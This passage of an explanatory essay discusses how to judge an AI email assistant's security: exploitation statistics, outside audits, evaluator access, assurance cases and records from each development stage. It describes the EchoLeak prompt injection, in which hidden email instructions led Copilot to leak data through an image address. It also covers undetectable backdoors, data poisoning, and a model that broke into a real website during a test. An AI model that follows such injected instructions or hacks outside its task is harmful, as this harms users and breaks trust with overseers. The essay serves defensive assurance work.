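Someone may also know about a flaw and keep it secret. Some groups do this with zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND, an American research organisation, obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from one such group. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied how long they stay out of public view and how often somebody else finds them independently. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, as SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang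 around a long time* (2017) reports. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) adds that 40 per cent were still unknown to the public, and that the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days.

So for most of these flaws, somebody had a way to attack for years while the public record showed no exploitation. The email assistant's two years is much shorter than the average.

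The data come from a single collection, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes as small and possibly unusual. They also measure how often a secret flaw becomes public, but a defender wants to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Flaws that nobody has found can't be included at all. The RAND average is therefore a poor estimate of how long a typical flaw lasts, but it is good evidence that flaws worth exploiting often remain unknown to the public for a long time.

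### Why so few recorded flaws have a known exploitation

Public databases identify each recorded vulnerability by a CVE number. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks flaws attackers are known to have used, put the exploited share at about 1.4 per cent.

Recorded vulnerabilities are confirmed flaws, so they can be used to check whether a lack of known exploitation is a sign of security. Nearly 99 in 100 have no known exploitation, so anyone relying on that sign would have missed almost all of them. The comparison is rough because owners often repair a flaw once they hear of it, and much of the software is of little interest to attackers. Still, it suggests that the 2.7 per cent assumed in the email example was not absurdly low.

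Both numbers in the fraction depend on who was looking, so 1.4 per cent is not the chance that attackers will exploit any given flaw.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit depends partly on how many flaws people find and record, and AI tools have made finding them much easier. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). These exploited flaws made up a smaller share of the total because the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

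VulnCheck notes that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but that only 126 had become published CVEs. If all the findings had entered the databases by November, the exploited share would have fallen further, from 1.4 to about 1.1 per cent, with no change in attackers' behaviour.

The upper number counts only exploitation that somebody detected and reported. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) found that more than 100 organisations were each the first to report evidence about at least one flaw in 2025, so the count depends on a large and uneven group of observers. It also depends on who compiles it. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, a little under half of them with identifiers from that year, while Google's threat researchers counted only 127 for the same year (Greig 2026, in *Google*).

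A flaw may also be on record because it was exploited. A separate VulnCheck report (2026) found that 56.4 per cent of the flaws from 2025 that ransomware gangs used were first discovered through attacks already under way. Flaws found this way raise the exploited share. A flaw that attackers use without anyone noticing is missing from both numbers. If there were 1,000 such flaws in 2026, the true share would be about 2.4 per cent, but the published figures would be the same.

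### A signature scheme that survived two years of review

Expert review is stronger evidence of security than operation without known exploitation, because people are known to have tried to break the system. But review can still fail, as it did with HAWK, a digital signature scheme from cryptography rather than machine learning. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find signatures that would resist quantum computers.

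HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. A researcher with no special knowledge of this branch of cryptography gave it occasional guidance, mostly about managing the project. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

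HAWK-256 was only a practice target that the designers provided for attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released program recovered a HAWK-256 key in less than four hours on a large server, while the two versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July. Doubling its parameters would have restored its strength but made it too inefficient to compete.

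Three of the four links were unusually strong in this case. The design was public and NIST had invited people to attack it, a successful attacker would know that the attack worked, and cryptographers build careers on publishing such results. The weak link was the chance that an attempt would succeed. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a cryptographer's blog post from 2026, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody had found one in HAWK. One of the two AI agents working on the idea dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

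When a system survives review, the reviewers who took part have failed to find a flaw with the tools and time they had. An attacker who can try more ideas more patiently might still find one, so the arrival of new attackers can be a reason to audit again.

Surviving long scrutiny is still some evidence of security. Anthropic set the same model to work on AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that researchers have attacked ever since. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which uses seven of the ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack would still require the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't break the full cipher. Two examples can't establish how much confidence each year of review justifies, particularly because broken schemes get more attention than unbroken ones. But the email assistant has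 had far less scrutiny than either scheme.

### Known attacks on AI systems

In 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material, follow the instructions, and put the material into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

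This is almost exactly the attack that the email assistant's owner fears, in a product that companies were already using. Until the researchers disclosed the flaw, Copilot's record showed no more sign of it than a secure product's would have.

Researchers can look for attacks instead of waiting for reports. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) did this with models shared on Hugging Face, a public website. Loading a model file can run code hidden in it, so a malicious file may take over the user's computer. The researchers reasoned that harmless models behave similarly while loading. They recorded the normal behaviour of about 1,600 models, such as which files the software opens, and checked each exception by hand. Their program then loaded other models and flagged any that departed from the recorded behaviour, for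 example by contacting a remote server.

Researchers collected 88,789 files from 40,162 repositories and could load 77,974 of them. A program flagged 23 of the loaded files, about one in 3,400, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran commands on the host computer, and others gave an outsider remote control of it.

The study shows that people have tried to attack users in this way, but not how many users loaded the 23 files. The number of malicious files may also be higher, because nobody inspected the files that the program passed, and about 12 per cent of the collection wouldn't run because other software was missing. The program caught all 31 attacks used as positive controls. However, it can't catch a file that detects the monitoring and hides its malicious behaviour. In this survey it also monitored only the loading stage, so it would have missed code that runs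 only when someone uses the model. The threat model excluded backdoors in the weights, because they change the model's answers and need not affect the computer.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of the mathematical attacks common in research papers. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then studied a commercial system that uses images of web pages, among other things, to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords.

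In July 2022 this system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the system. The attackers mostly used simple tricks. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and on some pages they left the logo out. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradients, though they acknowledge that nobody can be certain from the page alone.

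The sample contains only pages about which the system was unsure. If an attacker had computed a change that made the system confidently accept a page, the analysts would never have seen that page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

### What operating experience adds

Operating experience is still useful because it can show what real attackers choose to do, while laboratory tests only measure what they could do. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of behaviour, in that order. The last is a classifier that judges the content of a post, and it is the layer researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears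 can't easily tell which layer caught it. A team that tested only the classifier would learn little about how spammers fare against the whole system.

Experience can also show whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) compares an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on legitimate inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With A at 95 per cent and p at 1 per cent, the resistant model's accuracy must be above 94.05 per cent.

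Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build such models, and that many of the attacks are unlikely or have simpler remedies. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on how much damage an attack does compared with an ordinary error. If one successful attack did as much damage as 100 ordinary errors, the same reasoning would justify a resistant model with an accuracy of only about 47 per cent. The firm also has to estimate p, and its own records include only the attacks it detected. Even an accurate estimate describes last year's attackers, who may have used simple tricks only because those still worked.

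A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. It encourages people to look for flaws, and the firm can partly measure their effort. Someone who finds a flaw knows it and gets paid only for reporting it. Suppose a bounty on the email assistant gives a 0.7 chance that a skilled person looks for a flaw, a 0.6 chance that this person finds one if it exists, and a 0.9 chance that they then report it. A year without a valid report would lower the probability of a vulnerability from 50 to 38 per cent, a much larger drop than two quiet years produced in the original example.

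The size of the reward also matters. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's earlier proposal for a market in undiscovered flaws, where the price would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find one. Similarly, an unclaimed reward of £20,000 suggests that finding a flaw in the assistant costs more than that, provided that capable people knew of the offer and looked. It is not evidence that the assistant is secure against a thief who expects to make £50,000 from stolen invoices and would rather keep a flaw than report it.

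The number of submissions is a poor measure of how hard people looked. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a contest in which four teams got ten phishing pages past all seven detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries, but two people worked on the attack over 42 days. The third-place team was one person, who used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth team made almost 10,000 queries, nearly all of them automated. A firm that wants its bounty to count as evidence should therefore publish the reward and the rules, and ask all participants, including those who found nothing, how many people looked and for how long.

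## Outside audits and how separate pieces of evidence are combined

In an outside audit, the developer lets another organisation examine a system and report on whether the system meets stated requirements. The auditors often have access that is not given to the strangers whom a bug bounty invites to attack a system from the outside.

Outsiders are useful partly because they have different blind spots. If the email assistant's engineers believe that calendar invitations are harmless, they probably won't filter them or write test attacks that use them. An outsider who has never heard this might try one on the first day. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the centre found two new vulnerabilities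 and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

Outsiders can also reach a different judgement from the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of a risk report by Anthropic and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

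### What each level of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, trace the cause of a failure, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results.

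| Access | What the auditor can do | What a clean result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The attacks that the auditor tried fail |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the interior, such as the model's reasoning, or switch off some safeguards | The same, and which layer stopped each attack |
| White-box | Compute attacks from the weights, study internal activity, fine-tune | Stronger attacks fail too, and crude backdoors are less likely |
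| Records and staff | Read training data, code, logs and past results, and interview employees | The developer made and tested the model as it claims |
| Control of the installation | Build the software and compare it with what runs | The findings apply to the system in use |

Suppose 100 injection messages all fail against the email assistant. A black-box auditor learns only that they failed. A grey-box auditor who switches off the output filter might find that 40 of the messages make the model try to leak mail. The customer then knows that the assistant's security depends on the filter, so the filter needs the closest inspection.

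Later work suggests that access to a model's weights helps less than auditors might hope. In AuditBench, the most successful tools worked through the model's text rather than its internal activity, and the cryptographic proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who can see every weight. Records such as training data can be more useful. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the training data revealed the model's secret loyalty when questioning the model had not, although the poisoned examples were easy to recognise.

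### Who decides what the auditor may publish

Until recently, developers had a good deal of control over what outside assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with assessors, who signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depended on the results.

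A developer's right to block publication makes the favourable reports that do appear weaker evidence of security. Suppose an audit finds a flaw in 80 per cent of vulnerable systems and never raises a false alarm, and a customer initially puts the probability of a vulnerability at 50 per cent. A clean report from the only auditor lowers that probability to 17 per cent. Suppose instead that the developer hires three independent auditors and publishes one clean report if it receives any. A vulnerable system gets at least one clean report with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so the customer's probability should fall only to 33 per cent. The customer therefore needs to know how many audits began, as well as what the published one found.

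Auditors may also hold back when a company has no veto, because they depend on it for access even if they take no money from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies could drop out silently. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced this choice and had made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions.

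In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a time. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, with no other significant business with AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings.
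- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a few reasons, such as security and privacy, and only through a time-limited process.
- Companies don't retaliate, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can count on funding even if their findings are unflattering.
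- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own rules four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The rules cover audits of the company's written safety arguments and its safeguards, with grey-box access for testing the safeguards. They also cover its tests for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and investigations of serious incidents. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, lists the seven principles, which include agreeing on the scope and claims in advance and giving access proportionate to the task.

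Proportionate access is less than the signatories wanted. Agreeing on the claims in advance is an improvement, because a developer can't quietly weaken a claim that the auditor has refuted. Setting a fixed scope in advance is riskier, since an unexpected flaw may well lie outside it.

### How the new arrangements work

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Neely (2026) summarises the terms in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may say whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

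Such terms limit what readers can check in METR's first large assessment there, of how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about the redactions but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

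OpenAI chose four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but considers the arrangement short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

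In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx's objection seems strong, because employees often know which parts of a system everyone has neglected, and an auditor who meets only approved people may never learn about those parts.

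Much of this work concerns whether models deceive or disobey their developers. Someone auditing a system's defenses against outside attackers needs the same rights and faces the same shortage of resources. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model could become after hostile fine-tuning, it asked outsiders to review its experiments, because few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat them. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the procedure, but a review of methods does not verify the measurements.

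Giving auditors more access also creates risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI describes an outside test in which a configuration mistake connected the test environment to the real internet. A model then broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target. Such risks are a good reason to have auditors work on the developer's premises rather than to refuse them access.

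### Whether customers are using the audited system

An audit of the email assistant applies to one set of weights, one set of instructions and settings, and one version of the surrounding software, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI notes that the harness can change how a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes, so a customer who gets the audited weights in a different harness is using a system the audit did not cover.

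A cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short number (commonly 256 bits), helps to identify the files. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same one. The auditor can hash the weights, instructions, settings, filter rules and programs, and publish a signed list of the hashes. If the firm runs the assistant on its own servers, an administrator can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. A match shows that the files are the same as the auditor's, but not that they are free of backdoors.

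Auditors often read source code, but the computer runs a compiled program that may not match it. A reproducible build lets auditors check for most mismatches, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The auditor compiles the reviewed code and compares the file's hash with the hash of the developers' program. If they match, nobody has added anything to the program that isn't in the reviewed code, though the auditor and the developers still have to trust the compiler. Training is much harder to reproduce than compilation, because processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow. Two training runs can therefore produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

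These methods give little assurance to someone who uses a model over the internet, since the provider could publish the right hashes and run something else. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, but the customer must then trust the chip's maker. Cryptographic certificates can also show that answers came from the model the provider committed to. A simpler precaution is to send the same 200 prompts every week and compare the answers. This might reveal a switch to a smaller model, but not a switch to a copy with a secret trigger.

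### What a compliance certificate shows

A certifier compares an organisation's practices with a standard. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, is an international standard for managing information security that requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose safeguards and check that they work. The certificate shows that the certifier found such a process in operation, but the organisation's products could still be vulnerable to attack.

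A standard might require the firm to test its assistant for prompt injection every quarter, record the results and fix any serious problem. The firm could meet this standard and get its certificate by running the same 500 old messages each time and filing four clean reports, but an attacker who adapts may still succeed with only a few dozen messages. A more useful standard would also require a measured hit rate on positive controls and testing by an attacker with a stated budget.

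A certificate can still be relevant evidence. If the certifier confirmed that the firm keeps complete logs and reports incidents promptly, a record with no known exploitation is somewhat stronger evidence that the firm's systems are secure.

### An assurance case for the email assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. AI companies usually call theirs safety cases. Under OpenAI's definition, as Constantin gives it, the claims in a safety case should be specific enough to test with evidence and should name the conditions they cover.

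For the redesigned email assistant, the claim might be that a stranger who can only send email cannot obtain other people's mail through it. The argument is that a reply can't reveal what nothing behind it contains. The firm could support each step like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives only the current message and fixed instructions | Outsiders reviewed the code; staff put unique phrases in other mail and found none in 10,000 replies | No other program on the server passes mail to the model |
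| The weights contain none of the firm's mail | Records show that the firm downloaded a base model and never fine-tuned it | The base model's maker never had the firm's mail |
| The reply goes only to the sender | Outsiders reviewed the code; test logs list every outgoing address | Nobody has taken over the mail server |
| The reviewed system is the one in use | The build is reproducible and the hashes match | The person comparing the hashes is honest |

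Writing the case down this way helps a critic attack it. For instance, a critic could point out that software for running language models often stores partial calculations to save time. If the assistant reuses them between senders, a stranger might learn something about other people's messages from how quickly it answers, even though no reply contains anyone else's words. The firm would have to switch this feature off or narrow its claim. A critic might also ask for a positive control for the unique-phrase search, such as running it on a test copy with the assistant's memory left on.

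The claim fails if any step fails, so doubts accumulate. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four steps. If the possible failures are independent, the chance that all four steps hold is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

When several tests support the same step, their strengths can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two tests finds 90 per cent of the flaws that make an assistant leak, and neither raises false alarms. If their misses are independent, a vulnerable assistant passes both with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

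But suppose both tests search the replies for exact phrases, and 8 per cent of flaws leak mail only in paraphrase. Neither test can find those. To have a hit rate of 90 per cent overall, each must miss about 2.2 per cent of the other flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022², or just over 8 per cent. The table shows the effect on a customer who starts with even odds:

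| Tests passed | Chance that a vulnerable assistant passes | Probability of a vulnerability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 9.1% |
| Two independent tests | 1% | 1.0% |
| Two tests with the same blind spot | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| A hundred tests with the same blind spot | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Two tests with the same blind spot, and a person who notices half of all leaks, paraphrased or not | 4.0% | 3.9% |

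Adding one mediocre reader is worth more here than adding 98 further phrase searches.

The firm can look for this kind of dependence by running both tests on the same 100 leaky copies of the assistant. If the tests were independent and each missed ten copies, they would both miss only about one, so eight shared misses would be a clear warning. But if the people who prepare the copies didn't think of paraphrase either, both tests will look nearly perfect.

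An outside audit therefore adds less than it seems to if the auditors use the developer's test environment, the same published list of attacks, or the same language model to judge the answers. Hiring several organisations, as the September signatories recommend, helps only to the extent that those organisations work differently from one another.

### Cases written to persuade

The developer usually writes the assurance case and wants it to succeed, so critics object that the format invites one-sided argument. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A paid independent adviser had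 endorsed their work.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a developer can pay reviewers to attack the case. The Nimrod adviser's failure suggests that reviewers need a reason to look for faults as well as independence. The developer might offer £5,000 for each assumption shown to be false. It can do this and still meet the September signatories' condition that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings, provided that different people attack the case and judge it. Attackers can earn a reward for a failure that anyone can reproduce, because exaggerating won't help them, while the auditor who judges the whole case gets a fixed fee.

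This works only for claims that an attacker could refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science. AI companies seldom make structured claims about losing control of their models that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The claim about the email assistant is much easier to attack, because a single message containing someone else's mail would refute it.

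## What to examine before release, stage by stage

The firm fine-tuned its original email assistant on employees' old replies. The assurance case for the redesigned assistant depends on records showing that the firm downloaded a fresh base model for it and did not fine-tune that copy. Someone had to make those records at the time, because an auditor who arrived two years later with only the weights could not reconstruct them.

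This suggests a principle for planning an audit, which is to collect first the evidence that will soon disappear. How useful the principle is depends on how much evidence really does disappear, and that differs between stages:

| Stage | What auditors can check | What they can't recover later without a record | What they can't check yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Threat model, requirements, planned permissions | What the designers required before they saw any results | Whether the system meets the requirements |
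| Data | Sources, suppliers, labels, a screened sample | What a web page contained on the day of collection, and who labelled each example | What the model will learn from the mixture |
| Training | Code, settings, random numbers, access rights | The course of the run and the model's earlier versions | How the finished model responds to attacks |
| Finished model | Resistance to attacks, weights, internal activity | Very little, if someone keeps the weights | What an attacker can reach through the model's tools |
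| Assembled system | Permissions, filters, software, complete attacks | The exact configuration on a given day | What real attackers will try |

### Design

A threat model written after release may leave out the attacks that succeeded, because the writers already know which ones the system resisted. If testers find in June that the email assistant leaks mail through calendar invitations, the firm may be tempted to decide that invitations were never in scope. A threat model dated January would make that change visible.

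Permissions are also easiest to refuse at the design stage. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European standards organisation, requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. It also covers unused abilities, such as a model's ability to read pictures when the product only handles text. An attacker might still find a way to send the model instructions in a picture.

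The NCSC advises designers to ask what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since they can't rely on the model to detect this itself. For the email assistant, ordinary software could count the attachments that leave the firm each hour and raise an alarm when the number jumps.

Some design decisions are hard to reverse. A firm that reveals which open model it fine-tuned can't withdraw the information, and the NCSC warns that attackers can develop an attack on that model and then use it on the product. But customers need the information to judge whether they trust the base model's maker.

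### Data

The ETSI standard applies the principle most directly to data. It notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document how they obtained public training data. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time. If someone later reports that an attacker controlled a website in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site that month.

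An address and a date may not be enough to show whether the dataset contained a particular text, because a page can change several times in a day. A hash of each document would show this. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a billion documents would take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But changing one character changes the hash, so a developer who knows only roughly how the poisoned text was worded would need the documents themselves.

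Keeping the documents also creates problems, because a large archive is worth stealing and may contain personal data that the developer has to delete. The ETSI standard itself requires developers to securely delete applicable data when they retire a system. A developer should therefore decide before training which records to keep after the data is deleted.

Records of who labelled each example are just as easy to lose. If ten people each labelled 1,000 of the original email assistant's 10,000 training replies and one of them turns out to be dishonest, the firm has to re-examine all 10,000 unless it knows which ones that person labelled. The NCSC suggests dividing a dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it, and keeping earlier versions so that the developer can return to one known to be good.

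The NCSC recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have mainly tested the methods for finding poisoned examples in academic settings. Screening can remove obviously poisoned examples, but experiments with planted flaws have shown that a dataset can pass screening and still make a model misbehave.

### Training

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a 2026 guide, recommends isolating the machines used for training, limiting who can access them, and watching the training loss for anomalies. The loss measures how badly the model fits its training examples, and a sudden jump may mean that someone has tampered with the data.

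Monitoring the training loss might catch crude sabotage, but it would probably miss a careful attack because the loss is an average over many examples. In one experiment, about 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor. That many would hardly affect the average in a run with hundreds of millions of documents.

Other records from training take little space, such as the seed, a short starting number from which a program usually generates all its random numbers. If someone fixed the seed in advance, keeping it is enough to let an auditor check later whether the random numbers were tampered with.

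Developers can also save copies of the model at intervals during training. Suppose an auditor finds a backdoor two years later and the developer has 64 such copies, ending with the finished model. If the backdoor persisted once it appeared, and the auditor can test for it reliably, the auditor can find the first affected copy in six tests by halving the range each time. The auditor can then concentrate on the data and people involved in one sixty-fourth of the run. The developer also has a clean copy to restart from.

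The earliest records are the most likely to be missing, because people rarely keep careful logs of a prototype they expect to throw away. Many products begin as experiments, and the NCSC warns that starting in a less secure research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when the product goes into use.

### The finished model and the assembled system

The principle mostly fails for the finished model. If someone keeps the weights, auditors can attack and inspect them in five years, probably with better methods. The reason to test before release is that the people using the model would otherwise bear the risk in the meantime. The exception is a model that a firm uses over the internet. The firm may lose access when the provider replaces the model, so it should test the model while it can.

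The ETSI standard requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so the email assistant's owner could not rely only on the results published by the base model's maker. RAND adds that testers should check the test data for tampering. An attacker could conceal a flaw by removing the few test prompts that would reveal it.

Auditors can follow an attack from a stranger's message, through the model and its tools, to an outgoing email only once the system is assembled. Evidence can again be lost at this stage. Changing a sentence in the model's instructions leaves no trace in the weights, so the ETSI standard recommends logging such changes. It also requires operators to log what users and the system do. That log has to be running before the first real message arrives, because nobody can reconstruct unrecorded replies later.

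The developer has to record the data, training and configuration as the work happens, but experts can examine most of those records later. A firm that can't yet afford a full audit can still keep the records auditors would need.

### Whether early fixes are cheaper

A second reason usually given for examining systems early is that flaws cost far more to fix the later they are found. The claim goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and popularised it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), where one chart shows the cost rising about a hundredfold in large projects. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Boehm and Victor Basili later said that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, but closer to five times as much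 for small, non-critical systems.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind this claim. Nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's book or related works. The book's chart used data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, and the individual data points were never public. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

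They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, the stage at which each defect entered the project, and the stage at which someone removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects removed in it, so the figures include finding a defect as well as fixing it. The table compares the median time at the earliest and latest stages for which they had enough data:

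| Defect introduced during | Removed early | Removed late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in testing of single units | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.3 |
| Coding | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.6 |

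Only the increase for planning defects was statistically significant. Repair times varied so much that a doubling in the other rows is still possible. But a hundredfold increase would have turned 13 minutes into almost 22 hours, and even the slowest tenth of repairs showed nothing like that.

The study has limits that matter for a decision about auditing. Most of the projects were small, typically with teams of six or seven people. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work, inspect each other's, and have a coach who checks their records. This care might itself keep late repairs easy. Above all, the data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases before delivery too. That is a fair answer to those studies, but it leaves open how hard it is to repair a product that customers already use.

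Other evidence is mixed. Menzies and colleagues cite NASA data in which some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much on large projects, but their raw data are unavailable. The hundredfold figure may be right for some large systems, but it doesn't apply generally.

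### What a late repair costs for a model

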